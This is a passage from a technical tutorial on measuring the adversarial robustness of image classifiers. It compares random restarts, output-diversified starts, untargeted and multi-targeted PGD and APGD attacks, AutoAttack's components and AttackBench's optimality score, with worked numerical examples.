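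For the squeezed MNIST model, the better steps lowered accuracy by 31.6 points and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The same two changes lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 2.5 and 4.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the better steps lowered the squeezed model's accuracy by 20.0 points, compared with 5.3 for the restarts. The restarts' smaller effect may partly be because the CIFAR-10 attack used a hundredth as many of them as the MNIST attack.

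These contributions depend on the order in which the changes were made. Mosbach and colleagues added restarts only after tuning the steps, so their results don't show how much 10,000 restarts of the default attack would have lowered measured robustness. They also increased the size and number of steps together.

Restarts also changed which of two MNIST models ranked higher. With one start, the model that combined adversarial training with ALP looked slightly better than the one that used adversarial training alone. After 10,000 restarts it was 2.3 points worse, although that is a difference of only 23 images out of 1,000.

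To see why so many starts were necessary, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final cross-entropy of all 10,000 runs for individual images on the clean-pairing model. They marked the value $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.30, in each plot. At or above this loss, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.1. The nine wrong classes share at least 0.9, so one of them has at least 0.1 and the model errs or is exactly tied. On some images, only a few runs passed the mark. These images have a small $p$ in the formula.

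The results are strong evidence that squeezing and clean pairing provide almost no robustness, but the evidence against ALP is weaker. An MNIST model trained with ALP but no other adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as an adversarially trained model. Mosbach and colleagues do not determine whether ALP's modest gains are real or come from a loss surface that is harder to search.

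### Why random starts are so alike

The usual random start adds independent uniform noise to each pixel value, which changes the image but barely affects the model's output. In the cat example from the first section, a coordinated move changed the lead by 4.8. Uniform noise within the same limit typically changes it by only about 0.05 if every pixel value matters equally. The runner-up class is then usually the same from every start, and all the runs first move in similar directions.

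In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured how much the logits of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model differ between starting points. They generated ten starting points for each of 100 images and calculated the distance between the logits at each pair of points. The mean distance was 0.38 for uniform noise. Two steps of PGD after the noise raised it only to 0.43, presumably because those steps push every starting point toward the same kind of error.

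Their alternative, output-diversified initialization (ODI), spreads the starting points by what the model outputs. For each restart, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random point in $S(x)$.
2. Draw a random weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1 for every class.
3. Take two signed steps of size ε that increase the weighted sum of the logits, projecting back into $S(x)$ after each.
4. Start the ordinary attack from the resulting point.

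With $P$ for the projection, each step in the third stage is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla \sum_i w_i z_i(x^{(k)})\right)\right).$$

For the cat photograph, the first draw might give "cat" a weight of −0.8, "dog" 0.1 and "horse" 0.9. The two steps then lower the cat logit and raise the horse logit, so the attack starts where the model is closer to predicting "horse". The next draw might be 0.7, −0.6 and 0.2, which makes the model more confident in "cat" and may give the attack a worse start than the original image. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first ODI run is sometimes weaker than a run from uniform noise. ODI's advantage comes from using several different starts. The mean distance between their logits was 6.41, about 17 times the figure for uniform noise.

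Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start using 20 restarts and the margin loss. To keep the amount of computation equal, they replaced two PGD steps with the two ODI steps. ODI lowered accuracy under attack from 46.06% to 44.45% for the Mądry CIFAR-10 model and from 43.5% to 42.3% for an ImageNet model. For the Mądry MNIST model, accuracy barely changed, from 90.31% to 90.21%. They suggest that the MNIST model is less nonlinear, so varied inputs already give varied outputs.

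The choice of ODI settings mattered very little. On another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, mean accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47% across settings with 2 to 16 ODI steps and step sizes from ε/8 to ε. All these settings allowed a pixel value to cross its whole range.

On six other CIFAR-10 defences, going from one uniform start to 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing the 20 uniform starts with ODI starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. The largest drop was on feature scattering, one of the defences on which ordinary gradient steps worked badly in the previous section. Its accuracy was 59.69% with one uniform start, 56.49% with 20 and 39.52% with 20 ODI starts. This moved it from third place among the six to last. Better starting points closed most of the gap to AutoAttack's 36.64% without changing the loss or step size.

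### Dividing a budget between restarts and iterations

An evaluator who can afford $B$ gradient computations per image can run $B/K$ restarts of $K$ iterations each. If a run of length $K$ succeeds with probability $p_K$, the image survives with probability

$$(1-p_K)^{B/K}.$$

When success rates are small, the best run length $K$ is roughly the one that maximizes $p_K/K$, so doubling the number of iterations is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of success.

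For a fixed budget, several runs of moderate length can succeed more often than many short runs or one long run. Suppose the budget is 1,000 gradient computations, and a single run breaks an image with a probability of 0% at 20 steps, 20% at 100 steps and 25% at 1,000 steps. Fifty runs of 20 steps never break the image, but ten runs of 100 steps break it with a probability of 89%, compared with 25% for one run of 1,000 steps.

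Short runs against the ALP model that Engstrom and colleagues attacked stopped well before the attack had converged. Once a run is long enough for its loss to level off, more iterations add little to $p_K$, and restarts are a better use of the budget. This supports Gowal and colleagues' advice to tune an attack with a single start before adding more.

The benefit of extra restarts depends on the model. In Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ordinary PGD stagnated as they increased the number of restarts up to 180, with 200 steps each. On the Mądry MNIST model, they judged the number of restarts much more important than the choice of loss. They attributed this to the model being far from linear around each image, which creates local peaks where a run can get stuck.

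On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD stagnated before it had found every adversarial example. On the Mądry model, 180 restarts of 1,000 steps left accuracy at 44.51%. Tashiro and colleagues' first ODI attack reached 44.45% with 20 restarts of 20 steps, which is 400 gradient computations per image instead of 180,000. With a tuned step-size schedule, more ODI steps and 150 steps per run, 20 restarts reached 44.00%. Starting from more varied points was far more efficient here than repeating the same kind of start. Changing the target class at each restart also makes the runs differ.

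### Rerunning only the surviving inputs

Later restarts can skip every input that the attack has already broken. This saves time without changing the measured robust accuracy. With a maximum of $R$ runs, the expected number of runs for an input is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^R}{p},$$

or simply $R$ if $p = 0$. In the example with 100 inputs, 100 restarts of everything would take 10,000 runs. Skipping the broken inputs reduces this to about 5,350. The 40 easy inputs need only 80 runs between them, the 20 hard ones need about 1,270, and the 40 that the attack can never break need 4,000.

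Most of the compute therefore goes to inputs on which the attack fails every time, so running many restarts takes much more compute on a robust defence than on a broken one. After a single run with the better steps, Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST model had 39% of its images left to attack, while the adversarially trained one had 92.7%.

An evaluator who records the restart on which the attack first succeeds for each input can plot the full curve of accuracy against number of restarts without running more attacks.

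### 180 restarts of 200 iterations

A PGD attack with many restarts can give about the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack. In 2019, Qin and colleagues evaluated their own CIFAR-10 defence, which trains a model to behave almost linearly around each image. They used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradient computations per image, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, a difference of three images if both figures cover the full test set of 10,000.

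This was the only one of the 49 deterministic models Croce and Hein tested on which AutoAttack did not find a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. AutoAttack also needed much less computation. Its three gradient-based attacks use about 1,900 iterations per image, and Square Attack adds 5,000 gradient-free queries.

Five restarts of untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left the same model at 55.46%, 2.65 points above Qin and colleagues' figure. The number of restarts may not explain all of that difference. In their own CIFAR-10 tests, Gowal and colleagues ran 180 restarts, 20 for each of the nine wrong classes. If Qin and colleagues did the same, their attack also varied its target, and part of its strength came from that.

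## Untargeted, targeted and multi-targeted attacks

The margin loss always pushes an attack toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, regardless of the number of restarts. An evaluator can instead choose a wrong class for each run to target, which changes the direction of the search and can also change what counts as a success.

### Any error, one error, or each in turn

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any class except the correct one. A targeted attack aims for one wrong class $t$, and in the strict sense it succeeds only when the model predicts $t$. A multi-targeted attack aims for several wrong classes in separate runs but, like an untargeted attack, counts any error as a success.

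The right goal for an attack depends on the threat. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector, whose owner may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. But robust accuracy counts every kind of error, so an attack that must reach one specific class understates the model's vulnerability.

Suppose the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the cat photograph is 5/255 for "dog", 7/255 for "deer", and more than 8/255 for each of the other seven classes. The model is not robust on this image at ε = 8/255, but an attack that targets one of the nine wrong classes at random can succeed only two times in nine. If every test image were like this one, the measured accuracy would be 78% even with a perfect search, although the true robust accuracy would be zero.

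Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways to choose the target class. In the average case, the attacker picks a wrong class at random. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the one that is easiest to reach. This is the only case that measures vulnerability to any error. In the worst case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the hardest to reach.

The gap between the cases depends on how much the target classes differ in difficulty. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) measured attack success separately for each target class. As the allowed perturbation grew, success rose similarly for every target class and for untargeted attacks, but the perturbation size needed for a given success rate varied by class.

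Evaluators still use target classes that are hard to reach. *AGFT* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that match images with text, adds targeted attacks to its untargeted tests. These attacks target either a random class or the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. High accuracy against attacks on the least likely class is weak evidence of robustness, because that class is often among the hardest to reach.

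Researchers also disagree about which kind of attack is "stronger", partly because the word can refer to what an attack is able to do or to how often it succeeds. Forcing a chosen answer is harder than causing any error, so a targeted attack shows more capability but succeeds less often. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers usually report whichever result makes the stronger claim. Papers proposing attacks use targeted ones, since a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. For papers proposing defences, the stronger claim comes from untargeted attacks, because a model that resists every error also resists any particular error an attacker might choose.

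*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) concludes that targeted attacks are weaker than untargeted ones. Attacks with random targets reduced an undefended MNIST model's accuracy by less than 3%, while untargeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it to below 1%. Targeting alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because in Carlini and Wagner's own tests, their attack reached a random target on every MNIST image they tried.

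### Two restarts with three classes

Running a targeted search for every wrong class can find errors that an untargeted search misses. The example from Gowal and colleagues in the previous section, where only half of the random starts led to an error, shows why. It is a linear classifier with one input value and three classes. To put illustrative numbers on it, let δ be the change to the input, from −1 to 1, and let class 0 be correct:

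$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.3\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.7\delta.$$

Class 1 can't overtake class 0 anywhere in the range, since even at δ = 1 it is 0.2 behind. Class 2 overtakes class 0 once δ falls below about −0.71.

An untargeted attack on the margin loss follows the larger of the two differences, which is the class 1 difference when δ is positive and the class 2 difference when δ is negative. Only runs that start at a negative δ find the error, so at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

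A multi-targeted attack with two runs maximizes $z_1 - z_0$ in one run and $z_2 - z_0$ in the other. The run for class 1 always fails, but the run for class 2 decreases δ from every starting point, including positive ones, and always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues also give a more extreme example, in which class 2 becomes the runner-up only near the end of the range. Two untargeted restarts then succeed only 25% of the time, while two targeted runs are still enough. At about 13% per run, an evaluator would need 21 untargeted runs for a 95% chance of success.

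### The guarantee for linear models

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues is PGD with the loss $z_t - z_y$, where $y$ is the correct class and the target class $t$ changes with each restart. They prove that for a linear model with $C$ classes and a convex threat model, MultiTargeted finds an optimal adversarial example within $C - 1$ restarts. A threat model is convex if every point on the straight line between two allowed inputs is also allowed, as is the case with an ℓ∞ limit.

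The proof rests on the fact that the order of two maximizations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{x' \in S(x)}\,(z_t - z_y).$$

The left side is the untargeted problem, which is to find the point with the largest margin loss. The right side splits it into one problem per wrong class and takes the best result. In a linear model, each $z_t - z_y$ is a flat slope, so gradient steps climb toward its highest point from any start and can't get stuck on a lower peak. If $w_{k,i}$ is the weight of input value $i$ in logit $k$, and the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values play no role, the highest point can even be written down:

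$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} (z_t - z_y) = z_t(x) - z_y(x) + \epsilon \sum_i |w_{t,i} - w_{y,i}|.$$

One FGSM step on this loss reaches its maximum. The margin loss is harder to maximize because it is the maximum of several linear functions and can have a separate peak for each. The peak that PGD reaches depends on the starting point.

Gowal and colleagues tested how often this matters on a million random linear classifiers with one input value, drawing every weight and bias between −1 and 1. They considered only inputs with an adversarial example. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds by construction. Ordinary PGD never failed when both wrong classes could overtake the correct one, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one could, which implies that about half of the inputs had just one such class.

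In tests with more classes, ordinary PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. A robust model leaves few wrong classes reachable on most images, so an untargeted search is most likely to fail on robust models, where evaluators most need it to work.

### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

Exchanging the two maximizations is valid for any model, but the next step fails in a deep network because $z_t - z_y$ can have many peaks. A targeted run may then stop at a low peak, and with a fixed budget each class gets only a fraction of the restarts.

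Suppose an evaluator can run an attack on an image nine times, and only one of the nine wrong classes is reachable. MultiTargeted aims one run at each class, so only one of its runs can succeed. If that run has a 10% chance of success, nine untargeted runs do better when each has more than about a 1.2% chance. In a nearly linear model, the run aimed at the reachable class succeeds almost every time, so untargeted runs can't do much better.

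MultiTargeted can also do worse than an untargeted attack when the threat model is not convex, even if the classifier is linear. Gowal and colleagues construct examples in which the untargeted attack succeeds from more starting points, though a small shift in the input reverses the result.

They then compared the two attacks on real models, with the same number of gradient computations for both. Every run had 1,000 steps. On MNIST, ordinary PGD had 1,800 restarts and MultiTargeted had 200 for each of the nine targets. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD had 180 restarts and MultiTargeted had 20 per target.

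| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

On CIFAR-10, one MultiTargeted run per class was more effective than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD. The gains are small but hard to attribute to tuning, since Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD for each model and kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed.

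They explain the opposite result on MNIST by how linear the models are. They collected the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images and checked whether the gradients pointed in nearly the same directions. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models behaved almost linearly, while the Mądry MNIST model did not. A smaller MNIST model was closer to linear, and MultiTargeted did better on it for the same compute. This supports the explanation, though three MNIST models are a small sample.

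The choice of attack can also change how models rank. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet models that another group had trained against attacks with random targets. One of the models had extra layers for removing noise. This denoising model looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. A likely reason is that attacks can reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising model, so an untargeted search misses them more often.

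### The targeted DLR loss

Croce and Hein adapted their DLR loss, a margin divided by another difference of logits, to aim for a class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The untargeted version divides by $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$. If the targeted loss used that denominator, its gradient would be zero when the correct class has the highest logit and the target has the third-highest, because the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign and the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby.

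If the logits are (3, 1, 0, −2), with the correct class first and the third class as the target, the old denominator gives a loss of −3/3 = −1. When the attack raises the target's logit from 0 to 0.5, the loss is −2.5/2.5, which is still −1. With the new denominator, the same change raises the loss from −3/4 = −0.75 to −2.5/3.75 = −0.67, so the attack has a gradient to follow. Rescaling or shifting all the logits still doesn't change the loss, but the new denominator requires a model with at least four classes.

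A positive loss means that the target class has a higher logit than the correct class. The model's prediction is then wrong even if another class has the highest logit, so the attack can succeed without making the model predict the target.

### Targeted against untargeted APGD on 45 models

Croce and Hein ran APGD on the untargeted DLR loss with five restarts, and on the targeted loss with one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Every run had 100 iterations. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of the 36 non-MNIST models, with a median drop of 2.5 points across all 36.

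| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 50.26% | 41.74% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.27% | 32.34% |
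| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% |

The largest gain from targeting was 12.48 points, on the model trained with sensible adversarial training. Five of the six largest gains were on models that Ma and colleagues linked to imbalanced gradients. The only loss outside MNIST was 1.07 points on the Xiao model, whose discontinuous output makes gradients unreliable whichever class is targeted. Targeting was weaker on six of the nine MNIST models, stronger on two and tied on one, with no difference above 1.41 points.

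The targeted attack used up to 900 iterations per image, against 500 for the untargeted attack. Extra runs can't plausibly explain gains of 12 points, since Tashiro and colleagues gained only 3.2 points on feature scattering from using 20 ordinary starts instead of one. But extra runs could explain part of the typical gain. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 model, targeting gained 1.75 points here but only 0.46 in Gowal and colleagues' comparison at equal compute.

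Fixing a target can also make a complicated defence easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that gives each class its own detector and rejects an input if the predicted class's detector flags it. Its developers had tried to fool the classifier and every detector at once, although only the predicted class's detector matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, raising its score in both the classifier and its detector, and kept the best result over all classes. This lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. A multi-targeted attack also helped them lower the accuracy of another defence, an ensemble of two-class models, from a reported 57% to 5%. But they had also removed some operations that disrupted the ensemble's gradients, so the choice of targets may explain only part of the drop.

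A similar problem affects comparisons that change the loss and the targeting together. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping logits small with a bounded function. For an MNIST model without adversarial training, it reports 75.8% accuracy under untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and 38.6% under targeted APGD with DLR. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, it reports 51.5% and 46.2%. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues tuned their method separately for each attack, so the paired figures may come from different networks.

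Kanai and colleagues' conclusion that such methods remain effective against untargeted attacks doesn't follow, because every error the targeted attack finds is also an untargeted error. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of robustness to both kinds of attack.

### The cost of many classes

Targeting every wrong class takes nine runs on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. At 100 iterations per run, this requires up to 900, 9,900 and 99,900 gradient computations per image. Croce and Hein therefore always use nine targets, the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of them on ImageNet.

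The shortcut can miss an adversarial example if the only reachable class starts lower in the ranking, but it is still more likely to find one than random selection. Carlini and Wagner approximated their best case on ImageNet with 100 random classes, which gives any particular wrong class about a 10% chance of inclusion. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes beat ordinary PGD at equal compute on all three ImageNet models and on three of four CIFAR-10 models. None of these tests measured how many errors the remaining 990 ImageNet classes would add.

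Targeting saves compute for the FAB attack. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each iteration, which Croce and Hein found impractical for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and the target class, so the compute per run doesn't grow with the number of classes. It was also stronger on 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 models on which they could run both versions.

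### One untargeted run that nearly matches nine targets

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tried to get the benefit of targeted attacks from a single untargeted search. Their basic hybrid uses cross-entropy in APGD's initialization and the untargeted DLR loss in the main loop. On a deterministic model, cross-entropy supplies little more than the first gradient. That gradient matters because APGD's first step is 2ε long, enough to move almost every pixel value to one edge of its allowed range.

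An extended hybrid adds a few steps at the start of the main loop. Each step maximizes the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the class that currently has the tenth-highest logit. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from the tenth class. More usefully, the loss's denominator makes these steps lower the correct class and raise classes that an ordinary margin attack would ignore. For example, if the correct class has logit 3, the third and fourth classes have 0 and −1, and the tenth has −5, differentiating the loss gives a weight of −0.37 on the correct logit, 0.33 on each of the third and fourth, −0.29 on the tenth and zero on the runner-up. Once the choice of tenth class becomes stable, the attack switches to untargeted DLR.

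The table shows the results for models attacked at ε = 8/255 with 100 steps and one restart.

| Model | CE | DLR | Basic hybrid | Extended hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller network | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
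| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the extended hybrid came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack's result and took 275 seconds instead of 1,938, about a seventh of the time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked nine models under an ℓ∞ limit. On each, the extended hybrid closed between 68% and 99% of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR, but the targeted attack remained slightly stronger.

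These results help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of targeting, which Kanai and colleagues' comparison combined. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, going from untargeted cross-entropy to targeted DLR lowers accuracy by 2.99 points, of which 2.05 come from changing the loss while the attack is still untargeted. On the CIFAR-100 network, the change of loss accounts for 4.47 of 5.25 points.

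Much of the remaining advantage of multi-targeted attacks seems to come from the search's early direction rather than from a full run for every class. An untargeted margin attack tends to keep moving toward the wrong class that scored highest at the start. Targeting forces some runs toward other classes, but a different first step can have a similar effect.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity draw a narrower conclusion, that cross-entropy is the better loss for initialization and DLR for the main loop. Their evidence is that a reversed hybrid, which initializes with DLR and continues with cross-entropy, is weaker than the basic hybrid. But the reversed hybrid spends nearly all its steps on the weaker loss. Initializing with DLR still made the attack stronger than cross-entropy alone on all eight models they tested, lowering accuracy from 70.28% to 69.55% on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Using a different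 loss for the first step therefore helps whichever of the two losses comes first.

Their models include none of the defences on which targeting gained 12 points, so a hybrid may not be a safe substitute for targeting on those defences. Tashiro and colleagues' results on feature scattering are more encouraging, since their attack with 20 output-diversified starts and no targets came within 2.3 points of Croce and Hein's targeted attack.

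## Counting the worst result for each input across several attacks

No attack described so far is the strongest on every model, and two attacks that are equally strong on one model may succeed on different images. An evaluator can therefore run several attacks and count an input as robust only if all of them fail on it.

Suppose an evaluator runs several attacks on $n$ inputs. Let $r_{a,i}$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The per-example worst case is

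$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a r_{a,i},$$

while the accuracy under the best single attack is

$$\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{a,i}.$$

The per-example accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under any single attack. Like the single-attack result, it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy as long as every attack stays inside $S(x)$.

For example, suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly. Attack A breaks inputs 1 to 5 and attack B breaks inputs 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, so that is the result if only the best single attack is reported. Together they break inputs 1 to 8, which leaves 20%. A third attack that breaks only input 9 looks very weak, because the model keeps 90% accuracy against it, but including it lowers the combined accuracy from 20% to 10%.

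To calculate accuracy under the worst result for each input, the evaluator needs each attack's results on individual inputs. Two attacks that each leave a model with 50% accuracy could together leave it with anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how many inputs both attacks succeed on.

### AutoAttack's four members

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune.

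| Member | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | A low probability for the correct class | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | A chosen wrong class scoring above the correct one | 9 targets, 100 iterations each |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 targets, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | A wrong answer, by random search | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

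The two APGD members use the same step-size rule but follow different gradients, so a very confident model can cause one to fail but not the other. FAB approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves toward it. It is designed to keep the change small rather than to maximize a loss within a fixed limit. Square Attack makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that improve its loss. It is usually slower than a gradient attack, but masked gradients don't affect it.

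The table shows the accuracy that each member left on six of the models Croce and Hein tested.

| Model | APGD, CE | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model 2 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
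| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the Xiao model, whose output is discontinuous, FAB broke no images and Square Attack broke the most. Of the 10,000 test images, the other attacks broke 194 that Square Attack missed, which lowered the accuracy from 20.44% to 18.50%. On the Carmon model, an ordinary adversarially trained network, the other three attacks broke only one image that targeted APGD missed.

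The Carmon result is typical. On 25 of the 49 deterministic models, the combined accuracy was at most 0.02 points below the accuracy under the best single attack. The difference exceeded one point on only five models, four of which come from defences that Ma and colleagues linked to imbalanced gradients.

AutoAttack's larger benefit is that the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which member will work. Targeted APGD was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best member. FAB fell up to 59 points behind, and APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack each fell about 89 points behind on at least one model. But targeted APGD alone would not have been enough on MNIST, where Square Attack was the best member or tied for best on all nine models. Accuracy under the combined attacks was more than 10 points lower than the original papers reported for 13 of the 49 models, and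 more than 30 points lower for eight.

Combining attacks doesn't make up for running one of them too briefly. The longer Square Attack run described earlier reduced the Xiao model's robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% was probably still about 10 points too high.

### Running attacks in sequence

As with restarts, an evaluator can run different attacks in sequence and pass only the surviving inputs to the next one.

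The order of the attacks changes the amount of compute but not the result. In the ten-input example, suppose attack A uses 1 unit of compute per input and attack B uses 10. Running A first takes 10 units for A and 50 for B on the five inputs that A didn't break, or 60 in total. Running B first takes 100 units for B and 5 for A on the five inputs that B didn't break, or 105 in total. Inputs 9 and 10 withstand both attacks in either order.

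In general, if A breaks a share $a$ of the inputs at cost $c_A$ each, and B breaks a share $b$ at cost $c_B$, then A should go first when

$$\frac{a}{c_A} > \frac{b}{c_B}.$$

An attack that takes little compute and has a moderate success rate is therefore a good one to run first. How much compute the sequence saves depends on the model. If AutoAttack's four attacks ran in the order of the table above, no images would be left for FAB or Square Attack on the Pang network. On the Carmon model, about 5,950 of the 8,969 correctly classified images would go through all four attacks, so the sequence would reduce the work of FAB and Square Attack by only about a third.

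The order of the attacks does affect the result if an attack starts from the point where the previous one ended, as in Antoniou and colleagues' switching attacks.

Running each attack only on the inputs that survived earlier attacks also hides how strong the later attacks are. In the example, B breaks five inputs if it runs first but only three if it runs second. The drop in accuracy after each attack counts only the inputs that it broke and earlier attacks didn't, which can be far fewer than it would break alone.

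### Diminishing returns from similar attacks

Xie and colleagues measured what each extra attack adds on ten CIFAR-10 models. They started with PMA, their attack on the probability margin, and added 16 others one at a time. In 100 of the 160 additions, the new attack fooled the model on no more images. After all 17 attacks, accuracy was 0.07 to 0.99 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and about 0.1 points lower on most models.

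They also paired PMA with one other attack at a time. Adding PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points, probably because PMA already starts with what is effectively cross-entropy. Adding targeted APGD with DLR lowered it by 0.05 to 0.52 points, which was the largest drop from any pairing, or close to it, on every model.

The attack that is stronger alone isn't always the better one to add to another attack. On a model that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, the margin decomposition attack alone reduced accuracy to 68.59%, and FAB alone reduced it to 70.23%. But adding margin decomposition to PMA lowered accuracy by a further 0.17 points, while adding FAB lowered it by 0.27. Margin decomposition uses the same two-stage procedure as PMA, so its successes overlap more with PMA's.

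Xie and colleagues recommend PMA with targeted APGD as a faster replacement for AutoAttack. On their 29 models, accuracy under the pair was 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than under AutoAttack, and the pair took a quarter of the time. But all 29 are adversarially trained models from the top of a leaderboard. Both attacks also depend on gradients, so neither could do what Square Attack did on the Xiao model. Using the pair is therefore risky for a new kind of defence, though reasonable for a familiar one.

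### AttackBench: the best known distance for each image

The same principle can also measure how good an attack is. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, runs many attacks on the same images and records the smallest successful change that each attack finds. The smallest change found by any attack on an image becomes the reference for that image. An imaginary attack that always matched the reference would do at least as well as every attack tested on every image.

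These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against the limit ε, since an image counts as robust at every ε below its distance. AttackBench compares the area under an attack's curve with the area under the reference curve:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{reference}}},$$

where ρ is the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ is the largest limit considered. Each correctly classified image adds its distance $d_i$, capped at $\epsilon_0$, to the area. The score is therefore equal to

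$$\frac{\sum_i \max(0,\ \epsilon_0 - d_i^{\text{attack}})}{\sum_i \max(0,\ \epsilon_0 - d_i^{\text{reference}})},$$

with both sums over the correctly classified images. The next table works through three images with $\epsilon_0 = 10$.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 9 | none found | (6 + 1 + 0)/13 = 54% |
| Attack B | 6 | 5 | 8 | (4 + 5 + 2)/13 = 85% |
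| Reference | 4 | 5 | 8 | (6 + 5 + 2)/13 = 100% |

Attack B is better overall, but it scores below 100% because attack A found a smaller change for image 1. Cinà and colleagues average an attack's score over five CIFAR-10 models or four ImageNet models.

AttackBench allows every attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It enforces this limit by wrapping the model in code that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example the attack has found, even if the attack itself would return a worse one.

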